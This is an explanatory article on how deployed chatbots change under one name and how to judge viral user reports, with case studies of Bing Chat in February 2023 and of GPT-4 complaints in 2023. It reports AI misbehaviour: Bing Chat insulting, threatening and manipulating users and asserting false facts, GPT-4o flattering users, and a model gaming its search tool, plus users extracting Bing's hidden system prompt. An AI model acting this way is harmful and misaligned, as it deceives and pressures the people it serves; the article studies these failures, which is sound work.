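# When viral user reports correctly revealed changes in deployed AI models

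## How a deployed chatbot can change, and what one odd reply can show

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the coding assistants that share their models, run on their providers' servers, and the providers keep revising them while people use them. Users cannot see most of these revisions, but when a reply looks odd or poor, they often post a screenshot and say that the model has changed. Many of these posts have gone viral since early 2023. Some were right. In April 2025, for example, users complained that GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, had started to flatter them, and OpenAI soon confirmed that an update was responsible. Other posts were wrong, or described something real that was not a change in the model, and nobody could ever check some of them.

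Users talk to a *deployed model*, a system made up of the language model's weights (the numbers set by training), the instructions placed before every conversation, the routing between models and servers, the code that selects each word, and the surrounding software. A provider can change any of these without changing the product's name. Most viral complaints amount to a claim that one of these changes caused a *population-level shift*, and the evidence is usually a single conversation. A population-level shift is a change in how often a behaviour occurs across all use of the product, or across a definable part of it, such as one setting or one language.

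### What can change under one name

A deployed chatbot's weights change more often than its product name does. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training. Post-training follows a model's initial training on a large body of text. At OpenAI, it consists of fine-tuning on examples of ideal replies and then reinforcement learning, which makes replies that score well on a set of reward signals more likely. Changing how much each signal counts can shift the tone of every conversation at once.

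OpenAI still updates models in place. Its *Model Release Notes* record an update to GPT-5.5 Instant on May 28, 2026 that reduced overly long and bullet-heavy replies, though the company did not state whether new weights or new instructions caused the change. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that providers can release a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) under an old name without announcing it. Developers who reach OpenAI's models through its API, the interface for other people's software, get a "system fingerprint" field that helps them track such changes, but app users get nothing comparable.

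The *system prompt* is the set of instructions that the provider places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The provider can edit it without training the model, as OpenAI did on January 22, 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publishes only one version of the core system prompt for its apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, some chats with web search turned off use that version, and other chats use versions that the company does not publish. Edits to the app's prompt do not affect the API, so a developer and an app user can see different behaviour from the same Claude model on the same day.

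Routing adds another way for the system to change. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT switch between models automatically. That autumn it was sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to particular models. In March 2026 it made the smaller GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. A heavy user could therefore be moved to a weaker model halfway through a job, even though neither model had changed. Replies can also depend on the server, because servers can run the same weights on different software. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that identical open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have performed differently at different hosting companies. Differences in prompt templates, serving software or quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) could explain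 this.

A chatbot can also change when the company adjusts its settings, such as *reasoning effort*, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI deliberately lowered the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster replies. It also accidentally lowered the Extended setting. It restored Extended on February 4, so for 25 days people who had picked that setting got less thinking under the same label.

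The outermost layer is the *harness*, the software around a model that manages its context, tools and settings. It matters most in coding assistants, where it controls which files reach the model and what happens after an error. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists parsing rules, retries, timeouts and fallback paths among the places where such a system's behaviour can diverge. Editing any of them can lead the assistant to produce a different code change, even if the model's weights stay the same.

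### Why the same prompt gives different replies

All these layers can stand still and the same prompt will still bring different replies. Language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step, as Hydari and Iqbal explain, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The sampling code turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token with a pseudo-random number generator. The usual conversion is

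p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

where z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the *temperature*, a setting that evens out the probabilities when it is high and sharpens them when it is low. Take three candidate tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At T = 0.5 they are about 87, 12 and 1.6 per cent. One altered setting in the sampling code has made the least likely token more than five times rarer, with the weights untouched.

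The model adds each sampled token to the text and computes the scores for the next token from that longer text, so one odd token can lead to more. If, for example, each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being quite out of place, about 39 per cent of 500-token replies would contain at least one such token (1 − 0.999^500). The text usually recovers, but users may take screenshots of the replies where it doesn't.

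Setting the temperature to zero makes the code always take the top-scoring token, but in practice replies to the same prompt can still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from an AI company, attributes most of the remaining variation to server load. Computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition affects the sum: (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition inside the model. As load changes, so does the batch size, which slightly shifts the scores and occasionally changes which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

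A worse score on a rerun does not prove that anyone altered the model. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites work in which accuracy moved by double-digit percentages when the same test suite was run repeatedly at temperature zero. Yet *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* collected thousands of completions from OpenAI's API with fixed random seeds and found that they diverged at only a small number of token positions. The two findings are compatible if a rare early divergence changes the rest of a reply, which seems likely.

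### From odd replies to viral posts

A strange reply in a screenshot may result from a change to the system, chance, or context that the viewer cannot see. ChatGPT now draws on saved memories and earlier chats and shows the user which of them shaped a reply, but according to VentureBeat's *GPT-5.5 Instant shows you what it remembered*, a shared conversation does not include those sources. The screenshot may also be fake. In May 2024, absurd AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above Google's search results, spread across social media. Google acknowledged in its post *AI Overviews* that some were real, but said that a very large number of the shared images were fake, including some with dangerous advice about smoking during pregnancy that the product had never shown.

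Google suggested that people who came across such screenshots run the search themselves. This check is less conclusive for a chatbot, whose replies to the same prompt can vary. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a reply sampled from it shows a given behaviour, and reports many prompts for which this chance was above zero but below 1 per cent. If the chance is exactly 1 per cent, a sceptic who tries the prompt ten times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the behaviour. Failing to reproduce a reply therefore doesn't show that the poster invented it or that the company has since fixed the fault.

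Scale makes matters worse. The number of viral posts about some behaviour is roughly

uses × rate of the behaviour × chance that the user posts it × chance that the post spreads

and only the rate concerns the model. An illustration with invented numbers: people hold 5 billion conversations with a chatbot in a week, and in 1 of every 10 million the chatbot produces something bizarre. That gives 500 bizarre transcripts a week, every week, with no change at all. The volume is not fanciful, given that OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) describes the model as the everyday tool of hundreds of millions of people. Nor is the rate. Google put violations of its content policy at fewer than 1 in 7 million unique queries that brought up an AI Overview, which is the company's own count and leaves out answers that were merely wrong.

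The company's tests would almost certainly miss a behaviour this rare. Jones and colleagues say that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. If each query has a chance p of a bad reply, the chance of at least one in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 1 in 10 million and a test of 1,000 prompts, that chance is about 1 in 10,000. A provider can therefore truthfully report that it never saw the behaviour in testing, even though users of the same unchanged model run into it seventy times a day.

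Now let something change. The table carries the invented example through four different weeks, with 5 billion conversations in each.

| Week | Rate of the behaviour | Odd transcripts | Share that users post | Posts | Share that spreads | Viral posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 in 10 million | 500 | 1 in 50 | 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| Behaviour twice as common | 1 in 5 million | 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 20 | 1 in 10 | 2 |
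| Users twice as ready to post | 1 in 10 million | 500 | 1 in 25 | 20 | 1 in 10 | 2 |
| Topic already in the news | 1 in 10 million | 500 | 1 in 10 | 50 | 1 in 2 | 25 |

Someone who counts posts cannot tell the second week from the third, and would think quality had collapsed in the fourth, even though the model had not changed. Users can suddenly become readier to post for ordinary reasons. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* acknowledges that even subtle differences can disrupt people used to one model's manner, so the announcement of a new version probably sends many users looking for faults, including ones that were already there.

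Measuring how often a fault occurs requires counting replies instead of posts, and the provider is best placed to do that. In June 2026 OpenAI described a method called Deployment Simulation, which takes recent real conversations, replaces the old model's reply with one from a candidate model, and counts how often a fault appears. The company can repeat the count on live traffic after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper on the method, compares forecast with observed rates per 100,000 turns. A fault that occurs once in 10 million turns would appear in about one of every hundred samples of 100,000 turns, so the rarest faults would be hard to track even with this method.

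### Changes over time and behaviour under a condition

The rate in the formula is an average over very different kinds of conversation. Suppose a chatbot turns hostile in 1 of every 1,000 very long chats and never in shorter ones, and that 1 per cent of chats are very long. The overall rate is 1 in 100,000. If users start having longer chats and the share of very long ones rises to 2 per cent, the overall rate doubles even though the company has changed nothing.

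Such a behaviour is stable but conditional. It can be population-level, in that everyone who meets the condition runs the same risk, and it may be a serious fault. Microsoft considered Bing Chat's behaviour in long conversations serious enough to cap the number of turns in February 2023. But such a behaviour is not a change from an earlier version. A user who has a first very long chat on a Tuesday and posts that the model "got worse this week" has found a real problem but is wrong about when it began. Google's AI Overviews had a similar problem. One notorious summary answered the question of how many rocks a person should eat. Practically nobody had asked Google that before the screenshots circulated, and one of the few pages on the subject was a satirical piece on a geology software firm's website. The fault was already there but took an unusual query to expose, and the screenshots then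 led more people to enter that query.

A new version can also introduce a fault that appears only under certain conditions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 Thinking had begun calling its search tool superficially, as if it were a calculator, which the company named calculator hacking. Identifying such a change requires comparing the same kind of task before and after the release, not, for example, last week's short chats with this week's long ones.

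### When a report counts as confirmed

A user report counts as *confirmed* if the provider later describes a change that fits it, or if independent measurements show the shift. The provider's description must cover the same behaviour in the same product, and its dates must agree with the *onset date*, the day users say the behaviour began. A promise to investigate is not enough. A widely shared claim is a *false alarm* if tests or records contradict it, and *unresolved* if nobody could check it.

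Providers and outsiders can both confirm a change, but their evidence has different weaknesses. A provider knows what it altered and when, but has a reputation to protect. Outsiders have less at stake but much less access. They can give a model the same prompts on two dates and, with enough samples to rule out chance, show that its behaviour changed, but not which layer of the system caused the change. Many such tests use the API. Anthropic's edits to the Claude app's system prompt don't affect the API, so an API test that finds no change cannot refute a complaint about the app. Public data can help somewhat. For example, OpenAI reports that conversations from WildChat, an open collection of real chats, elicited calculator hacking at about the rate the company had seen in deployment.

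The confirmed cases are also a skewed sample, because most are ones that companies chose to write up. OpenAI had not proactively announced the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it expected to be fairly subtle, and it published a long account of what went wrong and why only after rolling the update back (returning users to the earlier version). In June 2025 it rolled back a version of o4-mini less than a week after deployment, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. OpenAI described that episode in one sentence of its release notes. Companies may not have mentioned other repairs at all, and a correct user complaint about one of those would still count as unresolved. The proportion of viral complaints that have been confirmed is therefore a poor guide to how often users are right.

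## February 2023: Bing Chat in long conversations

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine Bing with a built-in chatbot. The chatbot, soon known as Bing Chat, ran on a model from OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested billions of dollars. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the project at Microsoft that day, according to *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023). People had to join a waiting list to try the chatbot, and within a week some of those admitted were posting conversations in which it insulted them, pleaded with them or declared its love, sometimes under the name Sydney.

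Almost nobody had used Bing Chat before, so these users could report how it behaved but not whether it had changed. Microsoft soon confirmed that the behaviour was real and linked it to conversations that were longer than most.

### What the early users posted

In *Bing*, a blog post of February 15, Willison (2023) collected several of the best-known examples. In one, a Reddit user asked where *Avatar* was showing, meaning the sequel released in December 2022. Bing Chat replied that the film was not out yet. It then gave the correct date, February 12, 2023, but when the user pointed out the contradiction, it insisted that the year was 2022. It suggested that the user's phone might have a virus. By the eighth of the twelve user messages that Willison relays, the replies had turned hostile, complaining that the user was wasting the chatbot's time. The last reply offered the user a choice between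 apologising, dropping the argument and starting again "with a better attitude". Willison gives only highlights, so the full exchange may have been longer.

Another Reddit user asked whether the chatbot could remember their previous conversation. It replied that it could, and produced an empty box where the conversation should have been. When the user pointed this out, the chatbot's third reply was a plea for help with its lost memories. The user asked how that felt, and the chatbot wrote a long passage about being sad and scared. The screenshots show five exchanges in total.

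Other users had got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt, which gave its codename as Sydney and included an instruction not to disclose that name. Several people obtained nearly the same text, and Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that it was genuine. Marvin von Hagen, one of the people who had obtained it, later asked Bing Chat what it thought of him and whether its rules mattered more than not harming him. The chatbot searched the web, found his posts about the instructions, called him a potential threat and said its rules came first.

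Willison concluded that users probably hadn't faked the Reddit screenshots, because the examples resembled one another, the *Avatar* poster's history on the site looked genuine, and Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, had described having similar conversations. His judgement was reasonable given that week's evidence, though it relied on resemblance rather than any record of the chats.

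The press was covering the complaints by February 14, when Pringle (2023) published *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*. That night Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, spent about two hours talking to the chatbot. He had seen the screenshots and wanted to test its limits, he told Derek Thompson, a journalist unrelated to the Stratechery author, in *Bing chatbot gone wild* (Thompson, 2023). *‘I want to be alive 😈’* (Pringle, 2023) summarizes the published transcript in order. Roose asked about the chatbot's "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of a person that they hide and repress, and it listed destructive acts it would supposedly like to carry out. Later it gave its name as Sydney and declared that it loved him. When he replied that he was happily married, it contradicted him. The transcript ran to about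 10,000 words. Roose said that the declarations filled roughly the last third, and that he gave up trying to end them and closed the chat.

### Microsoft's explanation and the turn cap

Microsoft published its first assessment that week, in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. The post was out by the morning of February 16, when Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft* (2023) covered it. Microsoft wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could prompt or provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". It said this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected the tone of the person asking.

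Both are plausible for a model that computes each token from all the text before it. In a two-line chat, the latest question is most of that text. Near the end of a conversation like Roose's, a new question of 20 words would be about 0.2 per cent of it, if the system kept the whole conversation, and the model could easily respond to an earlier topic instead. Tone can also carry over, because the model has learned to continue a text in keeping with what came before. An irritable question makes an irritable reply more likely, which in turn makes the next reply more likely to be irritable.

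On Friday, February 17, Microsoft announced in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that users would be limited to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, with a turn being one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, they had to start a new topic, and the earlier context was cleared. Roose remembered a limit of about 11 replies shortly before the announcement.

A simple sum shows why this works without any change to the model. The overall rate of a behaviour is

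Σ (share of chats with n turns) × (rate of the behaviour in chats with n turns)

where the sum runs over every possible length n. The cap makes the share of chats zero for every length above five. It does nothing to the rates, so if Microsoft had lifted the cap the next day and altered nothing else, the hostile replies would have come back as soon as people started having long conversations again. Nor could Microsoft fall back on a rollback, as OpenAI later did with GPT-4o, because the new Bing had no earlier public version to return to.

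Users disliked the cap, and Microsoft began loosening it within days. On February 21, the company announced in *The new Bing and Edge* that it was raising the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, and acknowledged that many people had asked for longer chats. It also announced a test of a setting that would let users choose a Precise, Balanced or Creative tone for the chatbot. By March 8 the limits were 10 and 120, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10*.

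The cap probably wasn't the only fix. Roose noticed that after his article the chatbot would no longer discuss its feelings or its rules. Mollman (2023) likewise found, in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, that questions about Sydney now brought a polite refusal to continue. Microsoft had said little about how it did this, and either new instructions or a separate filter could explain it. Any such change makes the cap's effect hard to isolate. In Willison's account, the *Avatar* conversation turned hostile at the eighth user message, so a limit of five would have ended it in time. But other transcripts suggest that a cap alone would not have been enough, since the chat about lost memories fits within five turns and von Hagen's threat came in reply to a single quoted question.

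### How a common fault can be rare

By Microsoft's figures, few conversations were long, which helps explain how the company could write that "most of you won't run into it" while the internet was full of examples. Microsoft wrote in its post on the cap that about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* (Comeau, 2023) cites a spokesperson as saying that 90 per cent of sessions had fewer than 15 messages and less than 1 per cent had 55 or more.

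Neither source specifies whether the chatbot's replies count as messages. If only the user's questions count, 10 per cent of sessions reached 15 questions, the length at which Microsoft reported problems. If replies count too, 15 questions make about 30 messages, and the share of sessions that reached that length is between 1 and 10 per cent.

Microsoft never published the rate of hostile replies in long sessions, but suppose that 5 per cent of Bing Chat sessions were long, that 1 in 50 of those went badly wrong, and that short sessions never did. The overall rate would be 1 in 1,000, so a million sessions would include 1,000 that went wrong, enough for a week of screenshots. Someone who only looked up film times and recipes would never see the fault. An enthusiast who had 20 long sessions in a week would have a 33 per cent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.98^20), and enthusiasts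 and journalists are also the people most likely to publish what they find.

This behavior would hardly affect average satisfaction scores. Microsoft reported that 71 per cent of ratings on the AI-powered answers were positive. If each session produced one rating, a thumbs-down from all of those 1,000 users would lower the score by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

The same numbers may help explain why Microsoft's tests missed the behaviour, or at least its extent. In its post of February 21, Microsoft said that it would not typically find such "long and intricate chat sessions" in internal testing, and that it had opened the preview to discover unusual uses. Mollman reports that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

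Scott's claim is hard to accept as it stands. In the invented example, 10,000 test questions asked one at a time would reveal nothing, but 200 test conversations of 15 or more questions would have a 98 per cent chance of including at least one bad one (1 − 0.98^200). A company of Microsoft's size could easily pay people to hold 200 long conversations. Paid testers might not have thought to ask about Jung, but they would not have needed to if a dispute over a film's release date was enough. Microsoft had not been careless about testing in general. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) quotes the company's president, Brad Smith, on the "bespoke measurement pipelines" that its staff had built to study possible harms. Those pipelines would still have been a poor guide to long conversations if they contained few of them.

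### Did users provoke the replies?

Microsoft's first post said the problem with Bing Chat's tone "requires a lot of prompting". If users had to work hard to get a hostile reply, readers might discount the screenshots as the result of deliberate provocation.

Some users were plainly provoking the chatbot. Von Hagen asked it to weigh its rules against his safety. Comeau admits that he pestered Bing Chat and urged it to break free of Microsoft's rules. It gave him a series of identically formatted answers and falsely claimed that he had talked about switching to an iPhone 14. The chatbot said it had confused him with another user, and he worried that private conversations might be leaking. But a chatbot's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence, and nothing else in his account suggests a leak.

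Roose invited the monologue about destruction by asking for a shadow self, but he did not ask for the declaration of love and tried to change the subject once it came. In another exchange, which the *Washington Post* reported and Fortune (2023) relayed, the user did little to provoke the chatbot. It described itself as "betrayed and angry" after the user, who had asked it several questions, disclosed being a journalist.

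The *Avatar* and memory conversations both began with ordinary questions. The user in the memory chat asked about feelings only after the chatbot had started pleading. The *Avatar* user was right about the date, stayed civil throughout and assured the chatbot of their good intentions, but they were persistent. Most people whose search engine gets the year wrong would close the window and check the cinema's own page, which is one reason so few saw how the chatbot responded to a user who kept correcting it.

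This conversation also fits poorly with part of Microsoft's explanation. The user's tone was mild, so there was little hostility for the model to reflect. The chatbot's tone more likely came from its own earlier replies, though this is conjecture. It had already insisted several times that it was right, and another, firmer reply was a natural continuation. The original mistake may have come from the model's training. According to the revealed instructions, the model's own knowledge ended at some point in 2021, so relative to that knowledge a film due in December 2022 was still in the future.

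When a user tries to provoke a chatbot, the transcript is good evidence that the chatbot can become hostile to users but poor evidence of how often it does. Many people who use a public search engine will be rude, bored or curious about its limits, so provocation is best treated as one more condition alongside conversation length. Microsoft treated it this way when it listed the user's tone as a cause.

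### Complaints from India in 2022

A few days after the cap, people found that much of this had happened before. *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) linked on February 20 to a thread of the same title on Microsoft's support forum, dated November 23, 2022. In the thread, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained that a Bing chatbot had become rude after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". In *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, the scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus traced the thread to its source and found another complaint on the site, from December 5.

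Mollman could not authenticate Gupta's exchange, and Microsoft declined to comment on it, but the date is strong evidence that it was genuine. The thread appeared a week before ChatGPT launched and more than two months before the new Bing, so its author cannot have copied the style from February's screenshots. Microsoft also confirmed that Sydney was the codename of a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports that the Indian complaints concerned long conversations, which matches the condition Microsoft named in February.

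Microsoft's statement referred to "earlier models" and did not specify which model was answering users in India that November. The persona and manner were the same, but the weights may have been different. With that reservation, the launch exposed an existing behaviour to a far larger and more talkative audience. The record contains no evidence that a change to the model during February triggered it.

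It is less clear how much Microsoft understood beforehand. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of its web services, wrote on Twitter on February 19 that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later accepted that his team had missed some cases, Matsakis reports. The forum thread makes his account believable, because the customer service representative who answered one complaint there did not understand it and asked whether it concerned Bing. Bloomberg's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) says instead that the company had spent months adjusting its models to fix such replies. But the spokesperson Bloomberg quotes said only that Microsoft had learned from the earlier tests and was continuing to tune its techniques, not that it had known about the hostile replies. If Parakhin's account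 is right, accurate user reports sat on the company's website for almost three months without reaching the people who could act on them.

OpenAI may also have warned Microsoft. In June 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft earlier that year to slow down. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, OpenAI warned against putting GPT-4, its next major model, into the search engine without further training. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing* and Neowin's *Microsoft was reportedly warned about putting GPT-4 in Bing Chat too early* cover the same report, and Neowin's article notes that the *Journal* relied on unnamed sources. All three articles repeat one newspaper's reporting, so the claim is credible but much less secure than the evidence from the forum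 thread.

If the report is accurate, it lends some support to Willison's guess in February that Microsoft had skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback and relied on written instructions to control a newer model's behaviour. OpenAI had used that method, in which the reward signals come from people's judgements of sample replies, to train ChatGPT. ChatGPT had been public since the end of November and had produced nothing like Bing's range of strange screenshots. Willison also pointed to a line in the revealed system prompt that asked for replies to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". He presented his guess as a theory he was starting to form. It would explain why the chatbot became less polite as a conversation grew and the instructions at the top became a smaller part of the text. Microsoft's posts about the episode discuss the length and tone of the conversations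 but not how the company had trained the model, so they neither confirm the theory nor rule it out.

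## July 2023 to February 2024: complaints that GPT-4 had got worse

Bing Chat was new in February 2023, so its users could not tell whether it had changed. The next big complaints concerned GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which many people soon used every day. That summer users claimed that it had become less capable, but nobody showed that it had lost any ability. In November they called it lazy, and OpenAI accepted the complaints without publishing a cause. In February 2024 ChatGPT produced gibberish for a few hours, which OpenAI traced to a software fault the same day. OpenAI has since retired the models involved, so the test scores below do not apply to its current models.

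### The complaints of mid-2023 and OpenAI's denial

Complaints built up on Reddit and OpenAI's developer forum before the press covered them. Futurism quotes a user who wrote on June 14, 2023 that GPT-4's replies had been getting worse for "the last few days to maybe a week". One tweet on the subject reached 5.4 million views, according to DailyAI. On July 12, Business Insider reported that GPT-4 had become "lazier and dumber" because of a "radical redesign". VentureBeat repeated the story.

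Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice-president of product, replied on Twitter the next day that the company had not made GPT-4 dumber and that each new version was smarter than the one before. He suspected that people who used GPT-4 more were noticing faults they had missed at first, and he asked for examples of tasks at which it had got worse. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI*, one user sent a case in which GPT-4 found the right answer only at the second attempt, and Welinder called that a bug.

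Under Welinder's hypothesis, often called habituation, users can notice more failures even if the model has not changed. Suppose GPT-4 fails at 1 in 50 of a person's requests. Someone who makes 10 requests in the first week has an 18 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.98^10). If the same person makes 100 requests a week by June, they see two failures a week on average and may well conclude that the model has got worse. Willison (2023) also thought it more likely that people were noticing more flaws because the novelty had worn off, though he complained that OpenAI published no release notes that would let people check.

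OpenAI could have tested for habituation by comparing users who joined in March with users who joined in June. Habituation depends on how long a person has used the product, so the March group should become disappointed first, whereas a change to the model would affect both groups on the same day. Welinder's post didn't include this comparison. Outsiders could hardly make it from Reddit posts, partly because so many early users had started within weeks of the launch and would have tired of GPT-4 at about the same time.

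The complaints also had no clear shared start date. In the API, OpenAI labelled its versions of GPT-4 by date, so gpt-4-0314 dated from March 14 and gpt-4-0613 from June 13. In a developer forum post, *Experiencing Decreased Performance with ChatGPT-4*, KnowingStop (2023) blamed the June version. But the user Futurism quotes noticed a decline several days before June 13, and other complaints went back to the spring. Some of the complaints may have concerned a different change, or no change at all.

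Welinder's denial was consistent with users being right. If each version was smarter than the last, OpenAI had changed the model, and a version that does better on average can still do worse at a particular user's work.

### The March and June versions compared

That same month, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), of Stanford and Berkeley, published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which many people took as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. They gave identical prompts to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and to two versions of its cheaper predecessor, GPT-3.5. Both versions of GPT-4 were still available through the API, so the researchers did not have to rely on anyone's memory of how it used to behave.

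The first version of the paper covered four kinds of task. On 500 questions of the form "Is 17077 a prime number?", which also asked the model to think step by step, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 per cent in March to 2.4 per cent in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 to 86.8 per cent. For programming, Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that tests code automatically, and submitted each reply unedited. LeetCode accepted 52 per cent of GPT-4's replies from March and 10 per cent from June. GPT-4 directly answered 21 per cent of sensitive questions in March and 5 per cent in June, and its score on visual puzzles rose by about 2 percentage points.

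The prime-number result spread widely, but it was the weakest of the large effects, as the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued within days in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. All 500 numbers were prime, so the correct answer was always yes. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers (numbers that are not prime), the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". They judged that neither version was really testing for divisors. In one reply, the March version listed the possible factors of 19997 and simply asserted that none divided it.

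Accuracy on such a test is

q × a + (1 − q) × b

where q is the share of primes in the test, a is the share of primes that the model calls prime, and b is the share of composites that it calls composite. A model that always answers "prime" has a = 1 and b = 0, so its accuracy is q. One that always answers "composite" has a = 0 and b = 1, so its accuracy is 1 − q. On a test made up only of primes, q is 1, and switching from the first habit to the second takes the score from 100 per cent to zero. On an even mix, both habits score 50 per cent. And if the tester picks whole numbers at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 11 per cent are prime, the same switch *raises* the score from 11 to 89 per cent. The model knows no more about primes in any of these cases.

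Chen and colleagues added composite numbers to the test in a later version of their paper. On the mixed set, GPT-4 scored 84 per cent in March and 51 per cent in June. A model would get the June score by calling nearly every number composite. The March score seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's finding, because it is far too high for a model that calls every number prime.

The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30, so that the model could not take shortcuts. The later edition had no such filter, and about two-thirds of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5, while about 95 per cent have a factor below 30. If the March version still recognised 97.6 per cent of primes, its score of 84 per cent on an equal mix of primes and composites means that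 it got about 70 per cent of the composites right, roughly what it could have scored by checking only the last digit. The June version did not show even this modest skill when given the same prompt.

### Changed behaviour or lost capability

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argued that a model may have a capability without displaying it in response to a particular prompt. They said a model acquires its capabilities mostly in the long first stage of training, which companies never repeat for the same model because it costs too much. Later fine-tuning is cheaper, happens regularly, and can bring out a capability or suppress it, so one would expect a model's behaviour to vary a good deal between versions while its capabilities stay much the same. This argument is based on how companies train models, and it would not hold if a company quietly put a smaller model behind the same name. Still, to show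 that GPT-4 had lost a capability, someone would have to try many different prompts and fail with all of them.

The programming result illustrates the distinction. The prompt asked for the code only, but in June GPT-4 put formatting marks before and after it. A chat window would probably have displayed the marked code in a neat box, but the marks made LeetCode reject the reply. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test penalized the newer model for trying to be more helpful. They also wrote that the study did not evaluate whether the code was correct, which is not quite fair, since LeetCode accepted only code that passed its tests. Their objection about the formatting was valid, though, and in the later edition Chen and colleagues removed the added text and submitted the code again.

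| Test of GPT-4 | Edition | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes only | First | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Primes and composites | Later | 84% | 51% |
| Code accepted exactly as written | Both | 52% | 10% |
| Code accepted after removal of added text | Later | 52% | 70% |

With only 50 problems, the rise from 52 to 70 per cent could be partly due to chance, but GPT-4 could clearly still write working code. A person who copied code out of ChatGPT would hardly have noticed the change, while a developer whose software ran the replies automatically would have seen most of them fail.

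The later edition also contains better evidence than the prime questions that GPT-4 had lost a useful behaviour. Chen and colleagues asked the models to count "happy" numbers, which eventually reach 1 when repeatedly replaced by the sum of the squares of their digits. Without an instruction to reason in steps, GPT-4 scored 27 per cent in March and 32 per cent in June. With the instruction, it scored 83.6 per cent in March but 35.2 per cent in June. The March version did much better when it worked through the problem, whereas the June version mostly replied that there was just one happy number. The average answer to the prime questions had similarly shrunk from 821 characters to about 4, and Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced those short answers. A prompt that mostly produced correct answers in March could therefore fail in June, but these tests do not show whether different wording would have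 made the June version reason in steps.

Other changes look deliberate, or depend on very strict marking. GPT-4 answered 97.6 per cent of questions from an opinion survey in March and 22.1 per cent in June, when it tended to say that as an AI it had no personal opinions. When asked to put a yes or no in square brackets, it complied 99.5 per cent of the time in March and 0.5 per cent in June, because the June version capitalised the first letter. In one test with an automated research tool, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2 to 37.8 per cent. In at least one example, the March version had found the right answer but written it in a format the tool could not read.

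Ordinary randomness does not explain differences of this size. Chen and colleagues checked this by giving the opinion survey twice to each version of GPT-3.5. The March version changed 2.8 per cent of its answers between runs and the June version changed 7 per cent, compared with a 27 per cent change from March to June.

A model can also change for an individual user while its average score barely changes. GPT-4's score on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6 to 82.4 per cent, but 12.2 per cent of its answers were different. This means that between about 4 and 8 per cent of its answers went from right to wrong, and up to 4 per cent went from wrong to right. Someone who regularly asked about an affected topic could correctly report a decline that most other users never saw.

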